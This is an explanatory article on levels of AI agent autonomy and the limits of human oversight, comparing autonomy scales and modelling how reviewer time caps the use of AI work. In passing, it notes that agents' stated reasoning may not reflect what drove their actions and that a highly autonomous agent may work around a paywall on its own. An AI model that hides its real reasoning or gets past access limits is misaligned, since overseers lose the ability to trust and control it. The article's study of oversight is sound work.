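# Levels of AI autonomy and the limits of human oversight

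## What do autonomy and human oversight mean for an AI system?

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which its designers have set it up to run without a person's involvement. Human oversight is everything people do to monitor, check, correct or stop it. Engineers thought about both in cockpits and power stations long before modern AI, but both changed once organisations began giving AI systems whole jobs, such as processing documents, answering customers or repairing code. A person who asks a chatbot a question can read the reply, but one who hands over a day's work gets back a result with a long record of steps and has to decide how much of that record to read.

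### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text that produces new text in response to the text it receives. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call these steps a chain of thought and illustrate their benefit with a riddle about something dark in the morning that somebody grinds and then drowns. A model that answered immediately chose a sugar cube and justified it line by line. A model that wrote out its steps considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then correctly answered a coffee bean.

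An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, without step-by-step instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, the system acts, and the model receives the outcome and plans again. The system acts through tool calls. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a test, and surrounding software, known as a harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The paper uses words like "plan" and "reason" as shorthand for producing output that would count as planning or reasoning if a person had produced it.

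Definitions of an AI agent differ on whether it must operate with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, require only that the system take actions in some environment. The looser definition is more useful because it leaves open how closely people should watch an agent. Under the stricter one, a coding assistant that stops for permission before every change would hardly qualify.

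The reasoning trace is the written record of a model's intermediate steps, and for an agent it includes the actions taken. Suppose a company's billing program charges some customers twice in the month when they move from a monthly plan to an annual one, and a manager asks a software agent to repair the fault. An invented trace, much shortened, might run:

1. The complaint concerns customers who switched plans. Search the code for the part that writes invoices.
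2. Open that file. It adds a charge for every plan marked "active".
3. Look up one affected customer in a copy of the database. Two plans are active, the old monthly one and the new annual one.
4. A customer can have only one plan, so where there are two, the older one is a leftover.
5. Change the code so that it charges each customer for the newest active plan only.
6. Run the program's tests. All pass. Report that the double charge is fixed.

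Step 4 is wrong. Some customers deliberately pay for two plans, one for each of two offices, and after the repair the program will bill them for only one. Steps 5 and 6 follow sensibly from step 4, so nothing in them looks odd. The tests pass because none of them covers a customer with two plans, and the complaint that prompted the repair has gone away.

A real trace is much harder to read than this. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what an overseer would have to follow: the agent's chain of thought, the tools it selects and the inputs it gives them, its changing plans, its exchanges with other software modules and the content it produces, all of it dense and arriving fast. They add that the stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove the actions. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which it does. Step 4 is therefore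 evidence of how the agent arrived at its repair, but not a guaranteed account.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

People often run autonomy together with two other properties. Capability is how well a system performs a task. Agency, in the practical sense that matters for oversight, is the range of actions open to it: the tools it can call and the systems its permissions let it reach. (Feng and colleagues define agency more broadly, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and treat a short list of tools as one thing that restricts it.)

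They contrast two agents. The first has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has high autonomy and little agency. The second has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before it goes on, so it has more agency and less autonomy. A company can adjust agency and autonomy separately. If it takes away the billing agent's permission to change the live program, it lowers the agent's agency and makes that action impossible. If it makes the agent wait for a signature, it lowers the agent's autonomy, but the agent can still take the action once a person approves it.

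Capability can also vary separately from autonomy. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of better models. This works better as a definition than as a way to measure autonomy. To find an agent's level of autonomy, they propose running it on test tasks without help, then adding help in stages until it reaches a set pass mark. A better agent would rate as more autonomous on this test, whatever its designers intended. Capability also matters when deciding how much autonomy to give an agent, since there is little to gain from leaving it alone if it cannot do the job. But a high score is not enough to justify leaving it alone. Reid and colleagues point out that in many settings reliability, meaning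 consistent success across repeated trials, matters more than whether the system can succeed at all.

The billing agent can work in very different ways with the same model, tools and fault. As a tool, it helps a programmer who stays in charge. She finds the invoice file herself, asks the agent to explain a confusing passage, and accepts or rejects a line of code it suggests. She knows about the customers with two offices, so the mistake in step 4 does not occur.

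When she and the agent work as collaborators, the agent drafts a plan and she edits it. The agent does the searching and testing, and she decides which plan to charge for. Each can see the other's work, and she can take over whenever the agent starts repeating steps without making progress.

A limited-oversight agent receives the complaint in the evening, works through all six steps, installs the repair and leaves a two-line summary. People see little beyond results, summaries or exceptions. In this case, the summary is accurate but gives no indication that step 4 existed. Published scales divide this range of autonomy into finer levels.

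### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human oversight describe where a person is in relation to a loop, and people use them loosely. According to Mitchell and colleagues, "human in the loop" has several origins. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, people supplied the feedback that developers used for further training.

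Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system stops at set points until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the billing repair needs a signature before it goes live, the signer is in the loop. If it goes live after an hour unless somebody cancels it, the person who can cancel is on the loop. The two screens might look nearly identical, but when everyone is too busy to respond, the first arrangement leaves the old fault in place, while the second lets a bad repair go live and send out wrong invoices. Baum and Laux observe that older scales of automation treat this difference as one more small increment.

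The third position is out of the loop. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, use the term for a system that acts by itself under all conditions, including when errors or unexpected events occur. People decide only whether to use it and perhaps what task to give it. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners and high-frequency trading. Poretschkin and colleagues draw the other boundaries less strictly than Baum and Laux do. Their "in the loop" covers both a system that needs confirmation and one whose automatic decisions a user can correct afterwards, so a policy's promise of a human in the loop may refer to either.

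One person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, is on the loop for the route, and can at most adjust the emergency braking settings beforehand.

### What a reviewer can do, and when

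Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as monitoring plus intervention, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The billing agent's reviewer can exercise oversight by inspecting the trace, approving or refusing a proposed change, editing the plan or the code, taking over the job, or stopping the agent.

Designs differ in which of these they leave open. Feng and colleagues sketch one in which the user can rewrite the agent's plan directly and take control at any time. In another, the user can pause the agent and request changes but cannot take over. Their most autonomous design offers only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The EU's AI Act requires more for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limitations, monitor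 its operation, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

What oversight can achieve depends on when it happens. Before the agent starts, a person can limit what it may change, for instance by ruling out changes to the live program in the last days of the month. While the agent runs, a person can block or alter an action before it takes effect. Afterwards, a person can use the logs to improve the agent's instructions and perhaps send corrected invoices, but the wrong ones have already gone out. Baum and Laux put the boundary between "during" and "after" at the moment an output takes effect, however much time has passed. A review on Friday therefore still counts as "during" if the repair waits in a queue until then.

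Late review can catch faults that show up only across many cases. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, while a system designer monitors performance over many tasks for drift and eventually retrains the model.

Someone who must click "approve" on every change, and does so without looking, has the power to stop a change but does not exercise it. This person is in the loop by anyone's definition, but Baum and Laux deny that they are an overseer. On their account, an overseer stands outside the process, prepared to monitor it and in a position to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the same account to agents that do less critical work. Requiring an overseer to stand outside the process fits poorly with ordinary usage, in which an approver who reads carefully is surely overseeing something.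 Baum and Laux allow that one person may be both approver and overseer, with some risk to the critical distance that oversight needs. Their warning is sound either way, because counting approvals does not measure oversight.

### Checking an answer, checking the reasoning, authorising an action

Verification is the part of oversight that establishes whether an output or action is correct and wanted. A reviewer can verify the result of the billing repair by rerunning the case in the complaint and seeing whether one charge appears instead of two. That takes a minute, but the faulty repair passes. Checking the reasoning takes longer, because the reviewer has to read as far as step 4 and know, or ask, whether a customer may hold two plans, which the agent never looked up.

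Neither check can replace the other. In the riddle from Bengio and colleagues, the chain of thought reaches the right answer, the coffee bean, even though one muddled sentence says that the pencil and the candle fit well and then gives a reason that counts against them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to assess its operations as it runs. Their argument applies to the billing program, whose tests cover only some of the customers it has to bill. It does not hold for every task, since anyone can check a finished sudoku without knowing how it was solved.

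Authorising an action means deciding whether the agent may take it at all, on whose behalf and at what risk. This is separate from checking that the action is correct. A manager might refuse a correct repair because the invoices go out tonight, or permit one that nobody has checked. Requests for approval tend to combine authorising with checking. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a user who answers them has to give permission, assess accuracy, evaluate safety and foresee consequences while trying to get their own work done.

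Checkers make two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of wrong or dangerous items that a checker lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks or flags. If an agent proposes 100 repairs, 10 of them faulty, and a reviewer passes 3 of the faulty ones and blocks 9 of the 90 sound ones, the miss rate is 30 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. More than half of the 16 repairs the reviewer blocked were sound. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent.

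Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It raises the miss rate and can also undermine the human oversight planned in a system's design. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that users who overestimate a system may stop supervising it properly, so that it operates with more autonomy than anyone intended.

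## Which levels of autonomy have been proposed, and how do they differ?

Most scales of AI autonomy descend from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance. Nobody at the time could build a robot that would do such work alone. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank therefore looked for ways to get some of the benefit of an autonomous machine without having one. They proposed supervisory control, in which a person gives tasks to a machine and then monitors it, and a scale of automation that runs from fully manual to fully automatic.

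The original table filled three pages. Later writers usually reproduce a condensed list:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
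8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The boundary between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer needs a human's approval to act, whereas from level 6 it can act without approval unless a human objects. Other neighbouring levels differ much less. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer shows, and levels 7 to 9 in what it reports after acting.

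In 2000, Sheridan revised the scheme with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. They divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and rated the automation of each part separately. They wanted designers to choose how much to automate each part based on the effects on the person, including workload, complacency and loss of skill.

Suppose the billing agent searches the code and the database unprompted, works out the cause of the double charge alone, proposes one repair and waits for a person to approve it before installing it. Automation is high for gathering and analyzing information, and moderate for deciding and acting. The agent's mistaken belief that a customer's older plan must be a leftover arises during the analysis, but the only human check applies to the action. An overall rating of level 5 would hide the fact that the analysis is more automated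 than the action and goes unchecked.

The best-known scale of this kind is J3016, a standard for driving automation from the engineering body SAE International. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) summarises its levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car supports the steering, and at level 2 it supports both steering and acceleration. A level 3 car drives itself but relies on a person to take over when it cannot continue. A level 4 car provides its own fallback in some environments, and a level 5 car does so in all of them. The person's role is the same at levels 4 and 5.

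*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, cites the SAE driving levels as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. The precedent is weaker than it looks because every car on the SAE scale has the same job, while a single agent may both draft letters and change a payroll system.

### Scales that name roles

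*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) names its autonomy levels after the AI's role. The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, and it grades systems separately on performance and generality. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 1, the AI is a tool. The person fully controls the task and uses the AI for routine parts of it, as a writer uses a grammar checker. At level 2, the AI is a consultant that takes a substantial role, but only when someone calls on it, for instance to summarise a set of documents. At level 3, it is a collaborator, and the person and the AI set goals and tasks together as equals. The paper's example is a chess player who trains with a chess program. At level 4, the AI is an expert that drives the interaction while the person gives guidance or does subtasks.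 At level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent.

Morris and colleagues hold that better models unlock higher levels of autonomy but don't determine which level people should use. For example, a driving instructor will want a car that does not drive itself, even when any car can. Their predictions of how capable a system must be to unlock each level have held up less well. They expected full autonomy to come with AGI that performs at least as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults, and in 2023 they listed it as not yet unlocked. By June 2025, Feng and colleagues had named research systems that run without any user involvement. One was The AI Scientist, a 2024 attempt to automate scientific research from start to finish using models that were not AGI.

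The two groups mean different things by full autonomy, though. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI acts as people want and knows when to consult them. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a fully autonomous agent has no way to consult anyone and may have poor judgement.

Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To illustrate the scale, they keep the agent's model and tools the same and ask it at every level how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

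At level 1, the user is an operator and plans the research herself. The agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarizes a report when she clicks a button, and offers to complete the line when she starts writing code to chart a dataset. The design must leave the planning to her and make the agent wait for her request or approval before it acts.

As a collaborator (level 2), she edits a plan the agent drafted. She gives the agent the reading and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis for herself, and they work in parallel on a shared document. This requires a shared view of progress and a way to hand control back and forth.

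At level 3, the user is a consultant and the agent leads. It plans the literature review, asks her which areas to explore more deeply and checks its references with her. If she wants to see the research questions before the agent collects any figures, she tells it, and it rewrites the plan. She cannot edit the plan directly, so the agent needs richer ways to gather her views than an approve button.

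An approver (level 4) can see the plan, but the agent does not request her feedback on it. It contacts her only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and she can set beforehand which actions need her approval. An observer (level 5) receives a finished report with code and figures. Beyond that, she can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The differences are easiest to see in how agents handle small obstacles. If an article is behind a paywall, the level 2 agent tells the user, who decides whether to get it. The level 4 agent asks for login details if it finds a login screen and ignores other articles it cannot open. The level 5 agent works around the problem on its own. When choosing the report's format, a level 3 agent might ask the user what she wants, while the level 4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm.

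The two schemes use "consultant" in opposite ways. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that acts only when asked, while Feng and colleagues use it for a user whom the agent asks for advice as it runs the project. A manager who hears that an agent works "at consultant level" therefore cannot tell whether the agent or the user is in charge. The name of OpenAI's agent Operator adds to the confusion, because Feng and colleagues place it at level 2, where the user is a "collaborator", and reserve "operator" for users of products such as Microsoft Copilot.

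### Rating the task instead of the system

The Human Agency Scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) rates how much human involvement a task needs, so its numbers run opposite to those of scales that rate AI autonomy. At H1, the agent handles the task alone. At H2, it needs minimal human input to perform best. At H3, the human and agent work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4, the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not a better one.

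One study collected ratings for 844 tasks from 52 AI experts and from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, who rated tasks from their own line of work. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9 per cent of the tasks, and workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5 per cent. In 47 of the occupations, workers chose equal partnership most often.

Shao and colleagues present the workers' ratings as the involvement workers want. But they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so part of the gap may be a disagreement about what agents can do. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their ratings will also date quickly, because they were judging the agents of early 2025. They put most of the mathematicians' tasks at H5, for example, which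 could change with the next generation of models.

Some scales that look similar measure other things. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define higher levels by both less input from the user and less code from the developers, so a system moves up as the model makes more of the decisions that a programmer would once have fixed in advance. A scale from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability rather than autonomy. As listed by Cihon and colleagues, its lowest level covers tasks of a few minutes and its highest covers tasks of weeks or months.

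*From Prompts to Context* (2026) uses just three levels for generative AI: tool, partner and autonomous agent. The table below compares the scales with a similar division into tool, collaborator and limited-oversight agent.

| Scale | Tool | Collaborator | Limited-oversight agent | Where it does not line up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 2–4: computer offers options | None | 7–10: computer acts and may or may not report | At 5 and 6 the person approves or vetoes a proposal but does not share the work |
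| SAE J3016 (driving) | 1–2: car supports the driver | None | 4–5: car drives and provides its own fallback | At 3 the car drives, but a person must be ready to take over |
| Morris and colleagues | 1 (tool), 2 (consultant) | 3 (collaborator) | 5 (agent) | At 4 (expert) the AI leads while a person guides it |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 (operator) | 2 (collaborator) | 4 (approver), 5 (observer) | At 3 (consultant) the agent leads but keeps asking |
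| Shao and colleagues | H5 | H3 | H1–H2 | H4 could be a tool or a collaborator; the scale rates the task, not the system |
| *From Prompts to Context* | Tool | Partner | Autonomous agent | No step between partner and autonomous agent |

Cases in which the machine leads but a person still has to contribute are the hardest to place, as at SAE level 3, Morris and colleagues' level 4 and Feng and colleagues' level 3. How much the person has to read depends on how often the agent asks and what it asks about, neither of which can be inferred from the level number.

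### How to assign a level

Developers can declare an agent's level of autonomy themselves, since they know whether they made it wait for approval. Outsiders then have to trust that the agent behaves as its developers intended, but two proposals would let them check.

Cihon and colleagues read the agent's code without running it. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models, and scored applications on five attributes, with three grades for each. Two attributes concern impact:

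- **Actions:** whether the system can only converse, can use a few prepared tools, or can run any code.
- **Environment:** whether it works within tight limits, in a protected container that keeps it from altering the machine it runs on, or with full access to that machine and the internet.

The other three concern oversight:

- **Orchestration:** whether exchanges between agents follow a fixed order, vary within limits, or can go on indefinitely.
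- **Human in the loop:** whether the agents always consult a person, do so only about when to stop, or never do.
- **Observability:** whether users get a dashboard or explanations, only logs, or nothing.

Many of the answers sit in individual settings. One, "human_input_mode", takes the values "always", "terminate" and "never".

Three researchers scored ten applications in this way. Eight received the highest autonomy grade for actions, and seven received it for never consulting a person. The method takes few resources, and it cannot set off a harmful action because the applications are never run. The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), but the figure for actions was only 0.30. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an application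 can do.

The settings can also be misleading. An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but it may continue without it after a delay if its developers have given it an automatic reply. The same value can therefore mean that a person is in the loop in one application and on the loop in another. Two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that involves a person and others that work without one. The researchers gave Dream Team the highest autonomy grade for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest.

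Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks approval before every mouse click. The code does not answer this question, and they suggest that the answer may depend on what each action can do.

Feng and colleagues propose running the agent instead, adding help in stages until it reaches the pass mark. In this "assisted evaluation", the helper may be a person or another AI system. The agent first works without help. In the second round the helper only approves or rejects actions, in the third it offers advice, and the help increases with each later round. The helper keeps a record throughout. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed to pass. Classifying a level 1 agent would take five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect.

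Feng and colleagues propose this but report no trial of it. The result also depends on capability, so an agent designed to wait for a signature could get the same level as one that cannot finish the job alone.

### Objections to the scales

Sheridan and Verplank never meant their levels to cover a whole job. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table described automation for "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to complex work by teams of people and machines. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

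Johnson and colleagues illustrate the problem with the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. The cars that finished were fully autonomous on the set course, but could not have made a trip to buy groceries. Some of the cars that failed could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they too would have been fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine, a task and a situation.

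To give an agent one overall level for a varied job, we need a rule for combining its levels on different tasks. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) uses the lowest, so an agent at level 3 in running experiments but level 2 in reasoning and forming hypotheses counts as level 2. This rule is sensible for certifying what an agent can do, but wrong for warning people about risk, because it leaves out the part of the work that the agent does with the least supervision.

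A higher level also may not always give the machine more power. Johnson and colleagues compare a computer that selects an option with one that only fetches the options. The second may have more influence if the person has no other way of knowing what the options are. The billing agent could list three possible repairs and leave the choice to the programmer, which is only level 3 on the 1978 scale. If all three repairs wrongly assume that a customer can have just one plan, the agent has made the mistake before the programmer chooses.

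An agent's level of autonomy can change during a job. A programmer might edit the agent's plan line by line, then tell it to carry on alone while she is at lunch. Roboticists have long worked on systems that shift like this, under names such as "adjustable autonomy" and "sliding autonomy". In these systems, a level describes only part of a job, so a log of when the level changed would be more informative than a single label for the system.

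A person's role is a poor guide to the mental effort it takes. Johnson and colleagues note that in one of Sheridan and Verplank's descriptions, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The person must therefore continuously watch and assess the computer's work, but the table lists neither watching nor stopping as a function. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment on a fast-changing control task in which people's workload and grasp of the situation depended on which part of the task the computer took over.

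People may not know what role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study of agent users in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over. A higher level of autonomy also does not necessarily make checking easier. An approver answers fewer questions than a collaborator, but each question may come after a long stretch of work that she has not followed.

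The most serious difficulty for human oversight is that the user may be another machine. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or an AI system. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, becoming that agent's user. If the medical agent consults its user at every turn, it has low autonomy on their scale, even if no person sees the questions. Cihon and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in AutoGen, where one agent talks to the person and runs many sub-agents that never do. A level therefore indicates something about human oversight only if it also specifies that the user is human.

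Defenders of the scales have conceded part of this. David Kaber of North Carolina State University questioned how researchers use levels of automation in the opening paper of a journal issue, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

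For AI agents, the better defence is that a level is a design decision about a task rather than a grade for a system. Morris and colleagues expect developers to run the same AI at different levels in different circumstances. On this reading, it is not a problem if one agent has several levels or changes level during the day, because its designer has made several decisions. Even the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which would cap an agent's level, would apply only to a particular set of tools and environment.

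This answers the objections about subtasks and changing levels. It does not help with mental effort or with agents that supervise agents, and people do not always use the scales this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses Feng and colleagues' five levels to help sort agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. But Feng and colleagues warn against inferring risk directly from the level. They judge a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself to be about as risky as a level 4 agent that can do so after one click of approval.

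Johnson and colleagues propose that designers instead start by listing what each party needs from the other at every step. In their worked example, a person who has to approve an action depends on the computer to give the reasoning behind its decision and say how confident it is. The person approving the billing repair would need to know that the agent had assumed one plan per customer, which no autonomy level would have required it to mention.

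## Why might human checking limit the use of AI work?

Someone has to spend time finding out that the billing agent assumed one plan per customer, and more time deciding whether the assumption is true. The argument that human checking limits the use of AI work starts from that time. It has four premises:

1. AI output grows faster than reviewers' hours.
2. Each piece of AI work needs a human check before anyone uses it.
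3. The cost of a check rises with the length of the reasoning behind the work.
4. Nobody can hand the check to a machine without losing its purpose.

If all four hold, the hours reviewers have available limit how much AI work people can safely use, and faster models do not raise that limit. Companies can still use work that nobody has checked. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect them to do so wherever somebody else bears most of the losses from a failure.

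### Recent versions of the argument

Catalini, Hui and Wu compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result was good, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad investment. More experienced people can foresee some outcomes, but they cost more. If one expert has twice the experience of another and earns three times the wage, the same check costs 50% more.

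Catalini and colleagues consider a task safe to hand over to AI when automating it costs less than a worker's wage and verifying it costs less than the company is willing to spend on checking. They expect the first condition to spread through the economy much faster than the second, though this widening gap is a result of their model rather than a measurement. They suggest that early AI products clustered in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check those in seconds.

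Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, describe the same pressure in scientific research. Verification debt is the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. The debt begins when somebody builds on an unchecked idea instead of treating it as provisional, and each further step makes a mistake more damaging and harder to trace. In their example from mathematics, OpenAI announced a result in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians were still working through the long manuscript a month later, when the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts on 372 families of problems.

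*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a software contribution arrives without a rationale, tests or a person who will take responsibility for it.

Few people dispute premise 1, that AI produces more output than reviewers have time to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a team's capacity for review does not grow just because its agents can produce more patches. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). An adult reads about 5 tokens a second. They also cite a figure from Anthropic of roughly 3,200 words of agent output for one user request. Reading that much at an ordinary speed takes more than 13 minutes, not including the time needed to check it.

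Supporters of the argument disagree about premise 3, that longer reasoning takes more effort to check. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) assumes that checking effort grows in proportion to output. Celik and Al-Hashimi deny that anyone can infer the effort from the length, because a brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. Catalini and colleagues' formula does not include length. The argument can hold without premise 3, but it then gives no reason to worry about long traces in particular.

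### A fixed review caps the speed-up

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours. An AI system does it in ten minutes, and a person then reviews the result for two hours. The job now takes two hours and ten minutes, which is about 4.6 times as fast. Even if the AI took no time at all, the two hours of review would limit the speed-up to 5 times. Cutting the AI's time to one minute would therefore raise the speed-up only to 4.96 times, whereas halving the review time instead would raise it to 8.6 times.

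This is an application of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. If the work that took a share f of the original time becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/k) times as fast. In the example, f is 0.8 because the AI takes over eight of the ten hours, and k is 48 because it does that work in ten minutes.

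The maximum speedup from AI depends heavily on how people spent their time before using it. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about AI in chip design, gives an example in which writing the design takes only a fifth of the original time. Making that part 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of just 1.235, and no writing tool could achieve more than 1.25. The paper also warns that real work does not run strictly one stage after another. A reviewer can start on the first half while the AI writes the second, which shortens the job without reducing anybody's work. A faster AI may also save no time if its output was already waiting for a reviewer.

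Even a speedup capped at 5 times is a large gain, such as when a reviewer spends two hours on a job that used to take ten. But under Amdahl's law, once the speedup is close to that cap, faster models add almost nothing unless the review gets shorter too.

Liang applies the same reasoning to human effort instead of elapsed time. In this model, a task is a series of decisions. Some are novel, meaning that the agent cannot predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify them. The person also spends a little effort checking every decision. If 10 decisions in 100 are novel and checking a decision takes a twentieth as much effort as making it, the person does 15 units of work instead of 100. A task twice as long takes 30 units. Better agents reduce the effort needed for a task of a given length, but doubling the length still doubles the effort.

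Liang acknowledges that this result is built into the assumptions, so it depends on whether people must in fact inspect some fixed fraction of the output. Liang allows that checking effort might stop growing with the task if tests or formal proofs can replace human inspection.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A person with several agents can review one agent's work while the others carry on. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can run this way the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from how long a robot can go without attention and how much effort the person spends attending to it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, expressed it as unattended time divided by attention time, plus one. The division gives the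 number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works, and adding one counts the first robot.

If an agent works for 20 minutes and its result takes 5 minutes to review, one person can supervise 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. If a newer model works alone for 60 minutes but its trace takes 20 minutes to review, one person can supervise only 60/20 + 1 = 4. Longer runs let one person supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than running time.

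Olsen and Goodrich saw this problem in robots. They imagined a robot that took instructions in formal logic and could then reason by itself for a long time. Writing the instructions might take so much effort that the operator would have less free time than before.

Crandall and colleagues call their figure an upper bound, and it assumes identical robots that do not depend on one another. Switching between robots also takes time, because the operator has to recall what each one was doing. If a reviewer needs 2 minutes to do this for each 20-minute job, every visit takes 7 minutes instead of 5, and fan-out drops from 5 to 3. In a mixed team, each robot must be able to wait while the operator deals with all the others. A 20-minute review is therefore too long if another agent needs an answer within 10 minutes.

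The hardest quantity to measure is how long an agent can safely go unattended, because it may need attention long before it asks for any. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that approaches its target at full speed while heading into a dead end. The billing agent was in the same position after step 4 of its trace.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's user tests, in *Fan-out*, the number of simulated robots one person could control in a search task levelled off at about eight. The plateau probably depends on the task. The numbers for coding agents are lower. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers experienced at running agents in parallel, and most ran two to four at once. They then gave 16 developers a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. On short tasks, these developers worked 63 per cent faster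 and supervised one more agent at their busiest. They did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. The tools made it easier to find the agent that needed help, but did little for the review itself.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Several agents may finish together and then none for an hour, so work can wait even when the reviewer has enough time for all of it. Fan-out does not account for this uneven timing. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a formula for the delay with one reviewer. If work arrives at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from arrival to the end of the review is s/(1 − utilisation), where s is the average review time and utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing.

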